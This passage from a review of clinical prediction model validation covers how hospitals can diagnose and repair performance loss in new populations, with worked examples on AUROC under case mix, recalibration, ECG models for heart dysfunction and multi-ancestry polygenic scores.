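A more serious objection is that small hospitals cannot afford local validation, because someone has to run the software, collect the diagnoses and analyse the results. They may also have too few patients. If a hospital can match 400 echocardiograms a year to an ECG, and 8% of them show LVSD, it will have 32 cases a year, enough to measure a sensitivity of 85% to within about 12 percentage points. Reaching 100 cases would take about three years, during which the model, the machines or the patients might change.

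Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. If a hospital checks a model every month and reacts to any result with a p-value below 0.05, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the model's performance has not changed. Quarterly checks reduce that chance to 19%, but a real failure may go unnoticed for longer.

Small tests can detect large failures. The Russian study had only 26 cases, but these were enough to show that the model's sensitivity was far lower than at Mayo. A hospital can also measure the number of rejected recordings and the share of patients flagged without knowing any diagnoses. If the model flagged 30% of 500 ECGs instead of an expected 20%, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and the hospital would have reason to check whether the model was wrong or the patients were sicker.

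Hospitals can also combine their own results with those from elsewhere. Suppose a practice with 32 cases of heart failure found an O:E ratio of 1.5. On the log scale, the sampling variance is about 1/32, or 0.031, and the variance between practices in the English study was 0.200², or 0.040. The local result gets a weight of 0.040/(0.040 + 0.031), or 56%, and the average of the other practices gets the remaining 44%. The combined estimate is about 1.23. The practice would still have reason to suspect that the model underestimated risk, but by much less than its own results suggested.

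Suppliers could do some of the work. Epic has announced that it will adapt a new version of its sepsis model to each site, according to Youssef and colleagues. But the company would then be assessing its own product, and the hospital would need enough expertise to check the results.

External validation seems necessary for small hospitals in particular, although Youssef and colleagues suggest it may be unnecessary. Small hospitals need results from elsewhere to decide which models are worth a trial and to interpret a local test with only a few dozen cases.

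## How can one tell why a model performed worse?

A model's AUROC can fall in a new population even if every risk it predicts is correct. Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups and correctly predicts their risks as 10%, 30% and 50%. Hospitals A and B each have 900 patients. The three groups are equally large at A, while at B 80% of patients are in the middle group and 10% are in each of the others.

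| Predicted and true risk | Hospital A, with / without the disease | Hospital B, with / without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 / 270 | 9 / 81 |
| 30% | 90 / 210 | 216 / 504 |
| 50% | 150 / 150 | 45 / 45 |
| All patients | 270 / 630 | 270 / 630 |

The AUROC compares each sick patient with each healthy one, which gives 270 × 630 = 170,100 pairs at each hospital. A pair counts as 1 if the sick patient has the higher prediction and as ½ if the predictions are equal. At A, the model ranks 96,300 pairs correctly and ties on 49,500, so its AUROC is (96,300 + 24,750) / 170,100, or 0.71. At B, it ranks 43,821 correctly and ties on 111,618, for an AUROC of 0.59.

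The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, and the disease is equally common. Only the case mix differs, meaning the patients' ages, severity of illness, other diseases and routes of referral. Patients at B are more alike, so it is harder for the model to distinguish those who have the disease from those who don't. This makes it less useful at B for choosing whom to test first, but a doctor can tell a patient "your risk is 30%" with equal accuracy at either hospital.

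Other measures need the same care. For type 2 diabetes, the sensitivity of polygenic scores rose at large genetic distances, possibly just because more people exceeded the cut-off.

### The AUROC to expect from the new patients

If the model's predictions are right, its AUROC in a new group follows from the predicted risks alone:

expected AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)wᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if pᵢ is higher than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula counts each patient as partly sick and partly healthy, in proportion to the predicted risk. At hospital B it gives 0.59, so an observed AUROC of 0.59 would be no reason to doubt the model, but an observed AUROC of 0.54 in a large sample would be.

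In *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020) illustrate this with a model that has one normally distributed predictor and is correct in its development population. They then change the patients, the strength of the predictor, or both.

| New population | Observed AUROC | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Predictor varies half as much between patients | 0.641 | 0.641 |
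| Predictor has half the effect | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

An AUROC of 0.641 can come from a correct model tested on patients who are similar to one another, or from a wrong model tested on more varied patients. Comparing it with the AUROC expected if the model were correct for those patients distinguishes the two cases.

In a real example from the same paper, researchers used a trial of 1,074 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, to build one model for any flare-up within six months and another for severe flare-ups. They tested both on 832 people from a second trial. The model for any flare-up discriminated less well than its predictions implied and overestimated risk, so case mix could not explain its worse performance. The model for severe flare-ups had an AUROC of 0.69 in both trials, close to the expected 0.71. Only the first model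 clearly failed, although both used the same list of predictors. But only 73 people in the second trial had severe flare-ups, so a moderate fault in the severe flare-up model could have gone unnoticed.

The observed and expected AUROC can match even when the predicted probabilities are wrong. If a model doubles everyone's predicted odds, both values may stay almost the same, so researchers also need to compare the number of cases with the number predicted.

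### Refitting the model locally

If the observed AUROC is lower than expected, the next step is to re-estimate the predictors' weights in the new patients. The refitted model shows roughly how well the same predictors can do there. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) makes both comparisons for a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and pupil reaction. The model's AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. The explanations differed widely between studies, as four of them show.

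| Study | Observed AUROC | Expected AUROC | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the AUROC fell because the patients were more alike, and refitting the weights would not have helped. In HIT I, the AUROC was slightly higher than in the development trial, but the patients varied so much that a correct model should have done considerably better. In HIT II, refitting the weights recovered only half of the shortfall, so the predictors may have been less informative or less well measured there. In APOE, the model ranked patients as well as a refitted one and much better than its predicted risks implied, probably because those risks were too close together.

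Nieboer and colleagues also tried a statistical test that checks only whether the AUROC in the new data is unusually low. The test flagged SLIN, even though the model's weights were fine there, and missed the problem with the weights in HIT I.

The refitted model's AUROC is too high unless researchers correct it for overfitting. Refitting a neural network or a polygenic score may also require far more data than one hospital has. Yagi and colleagues had enough data to train the same network at four hospitals, which amounts to the same comparison.

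Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease in which case mix explained about a third of the loss in performance. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in outside data, and adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68. The outside data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit patients who are similar to one another, so case mix may explain less of the loss elsewhere.

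### Reweighting the patients

Researchers can also compare the two groups of patients directly by pooling the datasets and fitting a membership model, which predicts which dataset each patient comes from. An AUROC near 0.5 means the groups are hard to tell apart. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* includes the outcomes as well as the predictors in its membership model, so the model can also detect a difference in how often the outcomes occur. The prediction model can still perform well when the AUROC is high, because the groups may differ in ways that hardly affect its predictions.

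The membership model also provides weights that make one group resemble the other. For example, a prediction model might be wrong for 5% of simple cases and 30% of complex ones. At the old hospital, 80% of cases are simple, so the model is wrong for 10% of patients. At a new hospital, only 40% are simple, so it is wrong for 20%. Giving each simple case at the new hospital a weight of 2 and each complex case a weight of 1/3 reproduces the old hospital's mix, and the error rate returns to 10%. If the weighted error rate had stayed at 20%, something other than the share of simple cases would have to be the cause.

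Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, applied this method to 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who received a new heart valve through a catheter. They built a model of death within 30 days using data from four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. At four of the five hospitals, there was a gap between the model's error there and its error on new patients from the development hospitals. Reweighting shrank or removed the gap at three of them, but a larger gap remained at the fourth. Only about 45 patients died at that hospital, so chance may have contributed.

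They also point out that membership models, which are usually simple regressions, separate the two groups with a straight boundary. They can therefore rate a patient far on the development side as typical even if the development data contain nobody similar. Their alternative is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct patients' data, and does so poorly for unfamiliar patients. At one hospital, the prediction error rose gradually as patients became less familiar, then jumped in the least familiar tenth.

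Reweighting works only for kinds of patient that appear in both datasets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore define a shared population. If a kind of patient makes up a share p of the old data and q of the new, its weight in the shared population is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is large only if both shares are. They then split the change in error into three parts:

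- the step from the old patients to the shared population, with the old relation between inputs and outcome
- the change from the old relation to the new one within the shared population
- the step from the shared population to the new patients, with the new relation

In the example, the shared population has 64% simple cases and an error rate of 14%. The first part is therefore 4 percentage points, the second is zero and the third is 6. A large second part would show that patients with the same recorded inputs had different outcomes, but not whether treatment, an unrecorded risk factor or a different machine caused the difference.

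### What to expect from polygenic scores and ECG models

Whether a model predicts an outcome from its causes or from its effects can also help explain a change in performance. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), a well-calibrated model that predicts an outcome from its causes should stay calibrated when the mix of causes changes, although its AUROC may rise or fall, as in hospitals A and B. If a model predicts a disease from its effects, a change in how common the disease is should worsen its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

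By this reasoning, a lower AUROC is more worrying for an ECG model that detects an already weak heart than for a model that predicts future disease from age and cholesterol, and the reverse is true of poor calibration. If neither measure changes, the new patients may have been too similar to the old ones to test the model properly.

Van Amsterdam checked part of the idea against 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data did not allow a similar check of calibration.

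The rule also assumes that the disease looks the same in every population. The Chagas models did much worse in a collection where more of the infected people had no symptoms, so a diagnostic model's AUROC can fall because the cases are milder. Polygenic scores depart from the rule because they rely mostly on genetic markers rather than on the causes themselves.

### Checking measurements and labels

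None of these calculations can show that a number means something different at the new hospital. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) found such a case when they moved an unplanned-readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly treats people with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients.

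Their method tests whether a change in one or a few variables can explain the losses across subgroups. It tests changes in a variable's distribution separately from changes in its relation to the outcome. The number of emergency visits ranked highest in both tests, which made the researchers suspect that its definition had changed. They found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, differences in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup, so retraining the model first would have been a mistake.

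Changes in laboratory testing can cause the same problem. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit, an Israeli health service, uses to choose patients for nursing follow-up. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new test kit for the enzyme LDH, and its monitoring system detected the shift in values a few months later. LDH was not an important input, so the switch may have done little harm to the predictions.

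Matching patients can reveal that a network relies on differences in equipment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar characteristics, the AUROC was 0.67. When they also matched on scanner and hospital procedures, it fell to 0.52, little better than guessing.

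The outcome labels need checking too. In another study cited in the same paper, seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. If a model has a true AUROC of 0.90, but 10% of the patients labelled as sick are healthy and 10% of those labelled as healthy are sick, its measured AUROC will be about 0.82, assuming the errors are random. Refitting would not restore the lost accuracy, and the drop could easily be mistaken for a failure of the model. A second expert who relabels a random sample of patients can show how large the problem is.

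Equipment and labels may change at the same time. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the drop in performance between the scanners and the annotators who label the images. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could occur. For example, a new scanner alone might raise the error from 10% to 14%, new annotators alone might raise it to 12%, and both together might raise it to 20%. The scanner adds 4 percentage points if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 6 points. The annotators' share is the other 4 points.

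### Deaths in American intensive care

*Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* (Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara, 2022) is the largest of these attempts to trace the cause of a loss in performance. It covers 70,126 intensive care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Singh and colleagues predicted death in hospital with logistic regression on 14 inputs, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They compared the ten hospitals with the most stays, and compared regions by pooling hospitals into four parts of the country.

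| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Stays used from each | 1,631 | 5,000 |
| Median AUROC in the new place | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Median change in AUROC | −0.018 | −0.001 |
| Middle half of the changes | −0.065 to +0.032 | −0.017 to +0.016 |
| Median calibration slope in the new place | 0.853 | 0.968 |

Models typically lost little performance between hospitals and practically none between regions. Some transfers still went badly. Models from the hospital with the most stays, where mortality was unusually low, lost a median of 0.087 at other hospitals. The regional models also had about three times as much training data and each drew on several hospitals, so it is unclear from this study which of these helped.

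Average accuracy also did not show differences between groups of patients. When models moved between hospitals, the share of deaths they missed typically differed by about 9 percentage points between a combined group of African American, Hispanic and Asian patients and all other patients. When models moved between regions, the typical difference was 4 points. The group with the larger share of missed deaths varied.

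To trace the differences between hospitals, the researchers used causal discovery, which infers a diagram of causes from patterns of association. If blood pressure differs between two hospitals but not between patients of the same age, the algorithm attributes the difference to age and draws no direct arrow from hospital to blood pressure. All 14 inputs differed between hospitals, but the algorithm drew direct arrows from hospital only to age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory measurements.

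The algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, allows for causes that nobody measured. It assumes that variables never affect each other in a loop, that no two effects cancel out exactly, and that its statistical tests correctly identify which variables are related. Such loops are common in intensive care, where heart rate and blood pressure affect each other. An arrow from hospital to patient also makes sense only if a patient's condition does not determine which hospital treats them, but doctors often transfer the sickest patients to particular hospitals.

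Even a correct diagram would show where the data differ, but not which difference made the predictions worse. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara found that the overall size of the shift in the data correlated only weakly with the loss of performance. A small shift in an important input may do more harm than a large shift in an input with little weight.

The direction of a move may also matter. A 2023 Canadian study found harmful shifts when models from community hospitals were used at academic hospitals, but not the reverse. This may be because academic hospitals see a wider range of patients, so their training data include more of the kinds of patients seen at other hospitals. However, the American readmission model came from an academic hospital and still lost accuracy elsewhere.

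### Is any prediction model ever validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Their first reason is that patients differ between places, even when studies use the same entry criteria. They cite a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, 0.65 deaths occurred for each one predicted, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model might therefore predict anywhere from about half to more than four times the number of deaths that occur.

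The second premise is that measurements vary. When 40 clinicians examined women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients they recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, partly because they disagreed about what counted.

The third is that patients and measurements change over time. Models predicting sudden kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals kept an AUROC of around 0.75 up to 2012 but increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became rarer. Acting on a model's warnings can also prevent the outcomes it predicts.

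Performance will therefore differ between places and periods, and a single external validation measures it in only one place and period. Good results from dozens of sites would be reassuring but could not guarantee the result at the next one. The paper also criticises journals that require an external validation in every article about a new model, because researchers may respond by reporting one favourable result.

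Recent evidence supports the warning about single tests. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Calibration was worse when the development and test patients were less alike, with correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. A good result may therefore just mean that the researchers chose a similar hospital. However, part of the correlation is almost automatic, because the similarity measure included how often the cancer returned, and a difference in recurrence rates directly affects calibration.

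If "validated" means guaranteed to work anywhere and at any time, the conclusion holds, but no blood test or scan could meet that standard either. A hospital choosing a model mainly needs to know whether it will work for its own patients. In *Targeted validation* (2022), published two months before the paper by Van Calster and colleagues, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues propose judging a model in the population and setting where doctors intend to use it.

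A hospital might adopt an ECG model only if it detects at least 80% of patients with LVSD. Suppose the model is tested on recent patients, recorded on the hospital's own machines, and detects 180 of the 200 with LVSD, or 90% (95% confidence interval about 86% to 94%). The hospital then has good reason to adopt it. Differences between this hospital and others hardly matter for the decision, because the model was tested where it will be used, but the hospital has learned little about how the model would perform elsewhere.

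Van Calster and colleagues accept that a study can inform decisions about one setting, and they recommend testing a model locally before using it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the word "validated". The word still matters because, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns, people may wrongly take it as a sign of approval for clinical use.

The third premise still applies to the hospital in the example, since any test uses past patients to inform decisions about future ones. The 90% result is good evidence only while the ECG machines, referrals and heart failure treatment stay much as they were during the test.

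## Can a model be repaired for a new population?

A hospital with a poorly performing model can change how it uses the output or change the model itself. The table lists the usual repairs in order of how much local data they need.

| Repair | What changes | Local data needed | Can it improve the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cut-off | The score at which doctors act | None to limit the number flagged; enough cases to measure sensitivity if that is the aim | No |
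| Shifted intercept | Everyone's odds, by the same factor | The frequency of the disease | No |
| Refitted intercept and slope | The level and spread of the probabilities | Predictions paired with outcomes | No |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the model's weights, starting from the old ones | Many patients with known outcomes | Yes |
| Retraining | All the weights, from scratch | About as much as the original developers had | Yes |

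Shifting the intercept and refitting the slope are both forms of recalibration, and one equation covers them:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's probability and q is the corrected one. Changing a while keeping b at 1 shifts only the intercept. Estimating both a and b from local outcomes is called Platt scaling. For example, with a = −0.5 and b = 0.8, predicted risks of 10%, 50% and 90% become 9%, 38% and 78%.

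The three patients stay in the same order, as they always will when b is positive. If the model gives a healthy patient a higher risk than a sick one, the corrected risks will be in the wrong order too. The AUROC depends only on order, so recalibration cannot change it. Recalibrating two groups separately can change how members of one group rank against members of the other, but not the ranking within either group.

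### The EchoNext-Mini test

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such corrections work for EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released ECG model. The model uses the ECG recording, age, sex and five standard measurements to estimate the probability of each of 11 heart conditions and of structural heart disease, defined as having at least one of them. Its developers trained it on patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York.

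The researchers ran the model unchanged on 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, all of whom had an echocardiogram within a year of their ECG, and on the 5,442 ECGs in the model's own test set. For structural heart disease, the AUROC was 0.790 in Boston (95% confidence interval 0.786 to 0.794) and 0.820 on the test set. Five of the 11 conditions had almost the same AUROC in both, but for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the AUROC fell from 0.859 on the test set to 0.783 in Boston.

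Race made little difference to the AUROC, which was 0.786 in White patients, 0.802 in Black patients, 0.778 in Hispanic patients and 0.806 in Asian patients, even though 69% of the Boston patients were White, compared with 29% in the New York data. Age mattered more. The AUROC was 0.773 in patients under 65, 0.751 in those aged 65 to 79 and 0.732 in those aged 80 or over. All three figures are below the overall 0.790, probably because the overall figure also compares old patients with young ones, who are easier to rank because structural heart disease affected 70% of the oldest group and 32% of the youngest.

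The probabilities for individual conditions were far too high. The table compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had each condition. The last column gives the average predicted risk in Boston after a correction.

| Condition | Test set, predicted / observed | Boston, predicted / observed | Boston, corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 34% / 5.3% | 40% / 5.1% | 4.6% |
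| Low ejection fraction | 35% / 17.7% | 40% / 16.0% | 21.6% |
| Thickened left ventricle | 40% / 19.5% | 42% / 22.4% | 21.1% |
| Fluid around the heart | 40% / 1.3% | 39% / 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Any structural heart disease | 41% / 42.6% | 44% / 47.2% | 46.1% |

For all 11 conditions in Boston, the model's probabilities were less accurate than giving every patient the average risk. But the predictions were also too high on the model's own test set, so the problem was in the released model, not the move to a new hospital.

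The network's weights support this. Each output has a bias term, which works like the intercept in a regression. For a condition that affects 5% of patients, the bias term would normally be near log(0.05/0.95), or −2.9. All 12 bias terms were within 0.05 of zero, as if half the patients had each condition. Developers sometimes give rare cases extra weight during training, which can have this effect.

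Otabor and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a prior shift:

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(π / (1 − π))

Here π is the frequency of the condition in the training data. Suppose π is 5% and the model gives a patient a risk of 0.40. The odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying them by 0.05/0.95 gives new odds of 0.035, or a probability of about 0.034. This is the usual correction for a change in disease frequency, starting from a frequency of 50%.

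A clinic could make the same decisions without correcting the scores by changing its cut-off. If it wanted to order a scan for anyone with at least a 10% risk of this condition, it could order one for anyone with an uncorrected score of 0.68 or above.

The training frequencies are public, so the correction needed no outcome data from Boston. On the model's own test set, it reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequency from 25 percentage points to 1.4. It worked less well in Boston for conditions whose frequency there differed from that in the training data. The corrected risk of fluid around the heart was still more than three times too high. Platt scaling on Boston patients removed that overestimate and also corrected the slopes, which a prior shift leaves almost unchanged. For a leaking pulmonary valve, the slope rose from 0.56 to 0.99.

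Even without correction, the model could help a hospital decide whom to scan first. If the Boston hospital could scan only 10% of these patients, it would find 19% of the cases of structural heart disease by choosing those with the highest scores for it, compared with 10% by choosing at random. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because doctors already prioritise patients, and everyone in the study had been referred for a scan.

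### Why the cause should come first

If the researchers had tested EchoNext-Mini only in Boston, its risk estimates, which were too high, would have looked like a failure to transfer. Platt scaling would have corrected the estimates there, but other hospitals would have kept using the faulty probabilities.

Recalibration can also make correct predictions wrong. Suppose a hospital has two ECG machines, and every patient has a true risk of 20%. The model gives the right risk for recordings from machine A, but a filter in machine B doubles the odds, so the model predicts 33%. If each machine records half the patients, the average prediction is 27%. Shifting the intercept until the average prediction is 20% changes the predictions to about 15% for machine A and 25% for machine B, so both are wrong. Changing the filter on machine B would correct its predictions without affecting those for machine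 A. It would also improve the ranking of patients across the two machines, which shifting the intercept cannot do.

Faulty outcome data are harder to notice, because recalibration makes the predictions agree with them. If doctors diagnose only half the cases of diabetes in a deprived area, recalibrating to the recorded diagnoses will roughly halve the predicted risks there. The model will then look well calibrated while underestimating risk in the people whose diabetes already goes undiagnosed. A similar problem may affect the Boston data. Otabor and colleagues counted a blank field in the echocardiogram record as no disease, and the field for fluid around the heart was blank for most patients. The true frequency may therefore be higher than 0.6%. If so, local Platt scaling would make the predictions too low.

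Retraining can also build a data error into the new model, as it would have with the readmission model that Singh, Xia and colleagues studied. If the AUROC has fallen only because the new patients are more like one another than the original patients were, refitting on a small sample would mostly add chance errors.

### Fine-tuning an ECG model

When researchers fine-tune a network, they often freeze the early layers, which detect general features of the signal, and adjust only the later ones. This leaves fewer weights to estimate, so fine-tuning requires data from fewer patients than training from scratch.

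Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Model Using Transfer Learning for Detecting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, measured the benefit of pretraining at two Korean hospitals. They first trained a network to reproduce 46 findings that the ECG software had reported, such as an irregular rhythm or a wide QRS complex. They then froze the first two of its four blocks of layers and fine-tuned the rest to detect LVSD. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, the AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.937 for the same network without pretraining. The paper reports the difference as non-significant, although the two confidence intervals do not overlap. Both hospitals used the same make of ECG machine, so the test does not show whether pretraining helps with unfamiliar equipment. Several researchers work for the company VUNO.

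The same team describes a "patient-wise recalibration" that raised the AUROC at the second hospital from 0.910 to 0.940 in patients who had been scanned before. Ordinary recalibration cannot improve ranking, but this method gives the network new information, namely up to three of the patient's earlier ejection fractions and the network's own earlier predictions. Without the ejection fractions, the AUROC was only 0.920.

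Pretraining can also reduce the number of diagnoses needed. *CardioLoom* (2026) describes a network pretrained on 2.8 million ECGs and their written reports. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Fine-tuning it with diagnoses from 10% of the training patients gave 0.559, slightly better than the 0.549 from training a network from scratch with all the diagnoses. But the full cohort had 233,798 patients, so even a tenth of its training patients is more than many hospitals could supply.

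Retraining from scratch may not be worth the effort even for a hospital with enough data. At Keio, the locally trained network did no better than the one from Boston.

### Preparing ECG models for unseen hospitals

Developers can also try to make a model robust before anyone uses it elsewhere. The simplest step is to standardise the signal. Otabor and colleagues reduced the Boston recordings from 500 to 250 samples per second, removed slow drift and put the leads in the order the network expected. Lee and colleagues also removed frequencies below 0.67 and above 40 cycles per second. A filter like this can make a sharp recording resemble a blurred one, but it can't restore the detail missing from a blurred recording.

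Without steps such as resampling every recording to one rate, a network may misread a recording completely, but these steps are seldom enough. The team that came fifth in the Chagas competition had resampled all its recordings this way, and its model still did much worse on the hidden data.

Pretraining on many sources exposes a network to more machines and patients. This variety probably helped the networks that Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned on one racial group, but a large collection does not guarantee good transfer. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* also tested eight pretrained models on lead II alone. ECGFounder, which had learned from more than 10 million ECGs, had an average AUROC of 0.945 on a Brazilian collection but 0.629 on the German PTB-XL. The best model, RELAY, scored 0.964 on the Brazilian collection and 0.784 on PTB-XL.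 The collections cover different diagnoses, so some of the gap may be due to harder tasks in PTB-XL. *CardioLoom* slightly outperformed an earlier pretrained network on its own hospital's data (0.624 compared with 0.615) but scored about the same on outside data (0.425 compared with 0.424).

Domain-generalisation training changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so the largest hospital has the most influence. Suppose three hospitals supply 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 patients. A network with error rates of 5%, 5% and 20% has an average error of 6.5%, while one with rates of 8%, 8% and 9% has an average of 8.1%. Ordinary training would favour the first network despite its 20% error rate at the third hospital, whereas a method that minimises the error at the worst hospital would favour the second.

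Another approach penalises a network if its internal signals reveal which hospital a recording came from. This can remove a shortcut, but it can also remove signs of disease. Mussabayeva and colleagues found examples of both, and the network that carried the least information about the device transferred worst. The evidence for this penalty is therefore weak so far, and neither approach can prepare a network for a filter that none of the training hospitals used.

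Tests of these methods are more convincing when the test hospitals differ more from the training hospitals. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a model trained at seven American sites and tested at three others, but all ten belong to the same three health systems, and 8.7% of patients had a low ejection fraction in both the internal and external test groups. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) reports a more demanding test on six outside datasets, with no local adjustment of the model or its cut-offs.

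### Combining GWAS from several ancestries

The most direct way to repair a polygenic score would be to run a large GWAS in the target population. Few populations outside Europe and East Asia have one, so researchers combine a small local GWAS with larger ones from elsewhere.

The simplest way to combine effect estimates from different populations is to average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose a marker has an estimated effect of 0.10 in Europeans, with a standard error of 0.01, and 0.04 in people of African ancestry, with a standard error of 0.03. The European estimate gets nine times the weight, so the pooled effect is 0.094. If the marker really is a weaker proxy for the causal variant in people of African ancestry, the pooled effect is more than twice as large as it should be for them.

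PRS-CSx, a method published in 2022, keeps separate weights for each ancestry and uses the linkage disequilibrium pattern of each. Like other Bayesian methods, it shrinks uncertain estimates towards zero. The GWAS share information about how strongly to shrink each variant. Ignoring linkage disequilibrium, the idea is roughly

weight = estimate × v / (v + s²)

where s is the standard error and v is the variance of the effects expected at that place in the genome. Suppose a small African GWAS estimates an effect of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.03. If v is 0.0001, the weight is only 0.006. If a large European GWAS shows that the variant probably matters, v might be 0.0025, and the weight becomes 0.044. The European data thus help to identify which variants matter, while the African data still influence the size of the effect.

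PRS-CSx then calculates a score from each set of weights and combines the scores. Finding the best combination still requires some data from people in the target population whose genotypes and traits are both known.

*Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives. BridgePRS fits a score in the large GWAS, then updates it with the smaller one. It keeps several correlated markers in each region, which helps if the causal variant is missing. XPASS estimates how similar the genetic effects are in two populations and borrows information between them to match. TL-PRS adjusts the weights of an existing score step by step, like fine-tuning a neural network. GAUDI gives a marker different effects on African and European segments of a person's DNA. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* reports that GAUDI improved prediction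 of some traits, such as white blood cell count, by more than 60% in African Americans.

No method of building polygenic scores is consistently best. *An Integrative Polygenic and Epigenetic Risk Score for Overweight-related Hypertension* compared ten methods in Chinese participants. PROSPER explained more of the variance than PRS-CSx in one group (an average of 4.87% versus 4.76%), but less in another (4.98% versus 5.54%). In *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction*, PRS-CSx was among the best of seven methods for height and body mass index in South Asians, but the sample of 6,179 participants of African ancestry was too small to show which method was best.

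Results for atrial fibrillation show how much these approaches can achieve. *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation* used GWAS with 269,746 cases and compared the new scores with a leading earlier one. The multi-trait version also uses scores for related traits, such as heart failure and blood pressure. The table gives odds ratios per standard deviation in the All of Us programme.

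| Ancestry | Earlier score | Multi-ancestry score | Multi-trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 1.59 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| East Asian | 1.64 | – | 1.82 |
| American | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| South Asian | 1.28 | – | 1.45 |
| African | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

The multi-ancestry score improved prediction in every group. On the log scale, the effect in people of African ancestry rose from 41% to 52% of the effect in Europeans. But the AUROC rose by 0.033, to 0.65, in Europeans and by 0.025, to 0.57, in people of African ancestry, so the gap in AUROC widened slightly. Adding ancestry-specific scores to one built from the pooled GWAS made almost no difference. Oselu and colleagues warn against crediting a new method with gains that come from more data, and this result suggests that most of the multi-ancestry score's improvement came from pooling the data.

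*A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* reports a similar gap for a new score, which explained 9.9% of the variance in BMI in people of European ancestry, 7.2% in South Asians and 2.6% in people of African ancestry. The South Asian GWAS contributed only 79 variants and the African one 945, so South Asians must have benefited mainly from data on other groups. This fits with their greater genetic similarity to Europeans.

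### Re-centring scores in the clinic

Even a multi-ancestry score can be higher on average in one ancestry than in another, which makes a single cut-off misleading. Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues (2024), in *Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores*, describe how eMERGE, an American programme that plans to give scores to 25,000 people, deals with this. It uses a person's principal components to predict the mean μ and variance σ² of the scores of people with similar ancestry:

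μ = α₀ + α₁PC₁ + α₂PC₂ + …

σ² = exp(β₀ + β₁PC₁ + β₂PC₂ + …)

z = (raw score − μ) / σ

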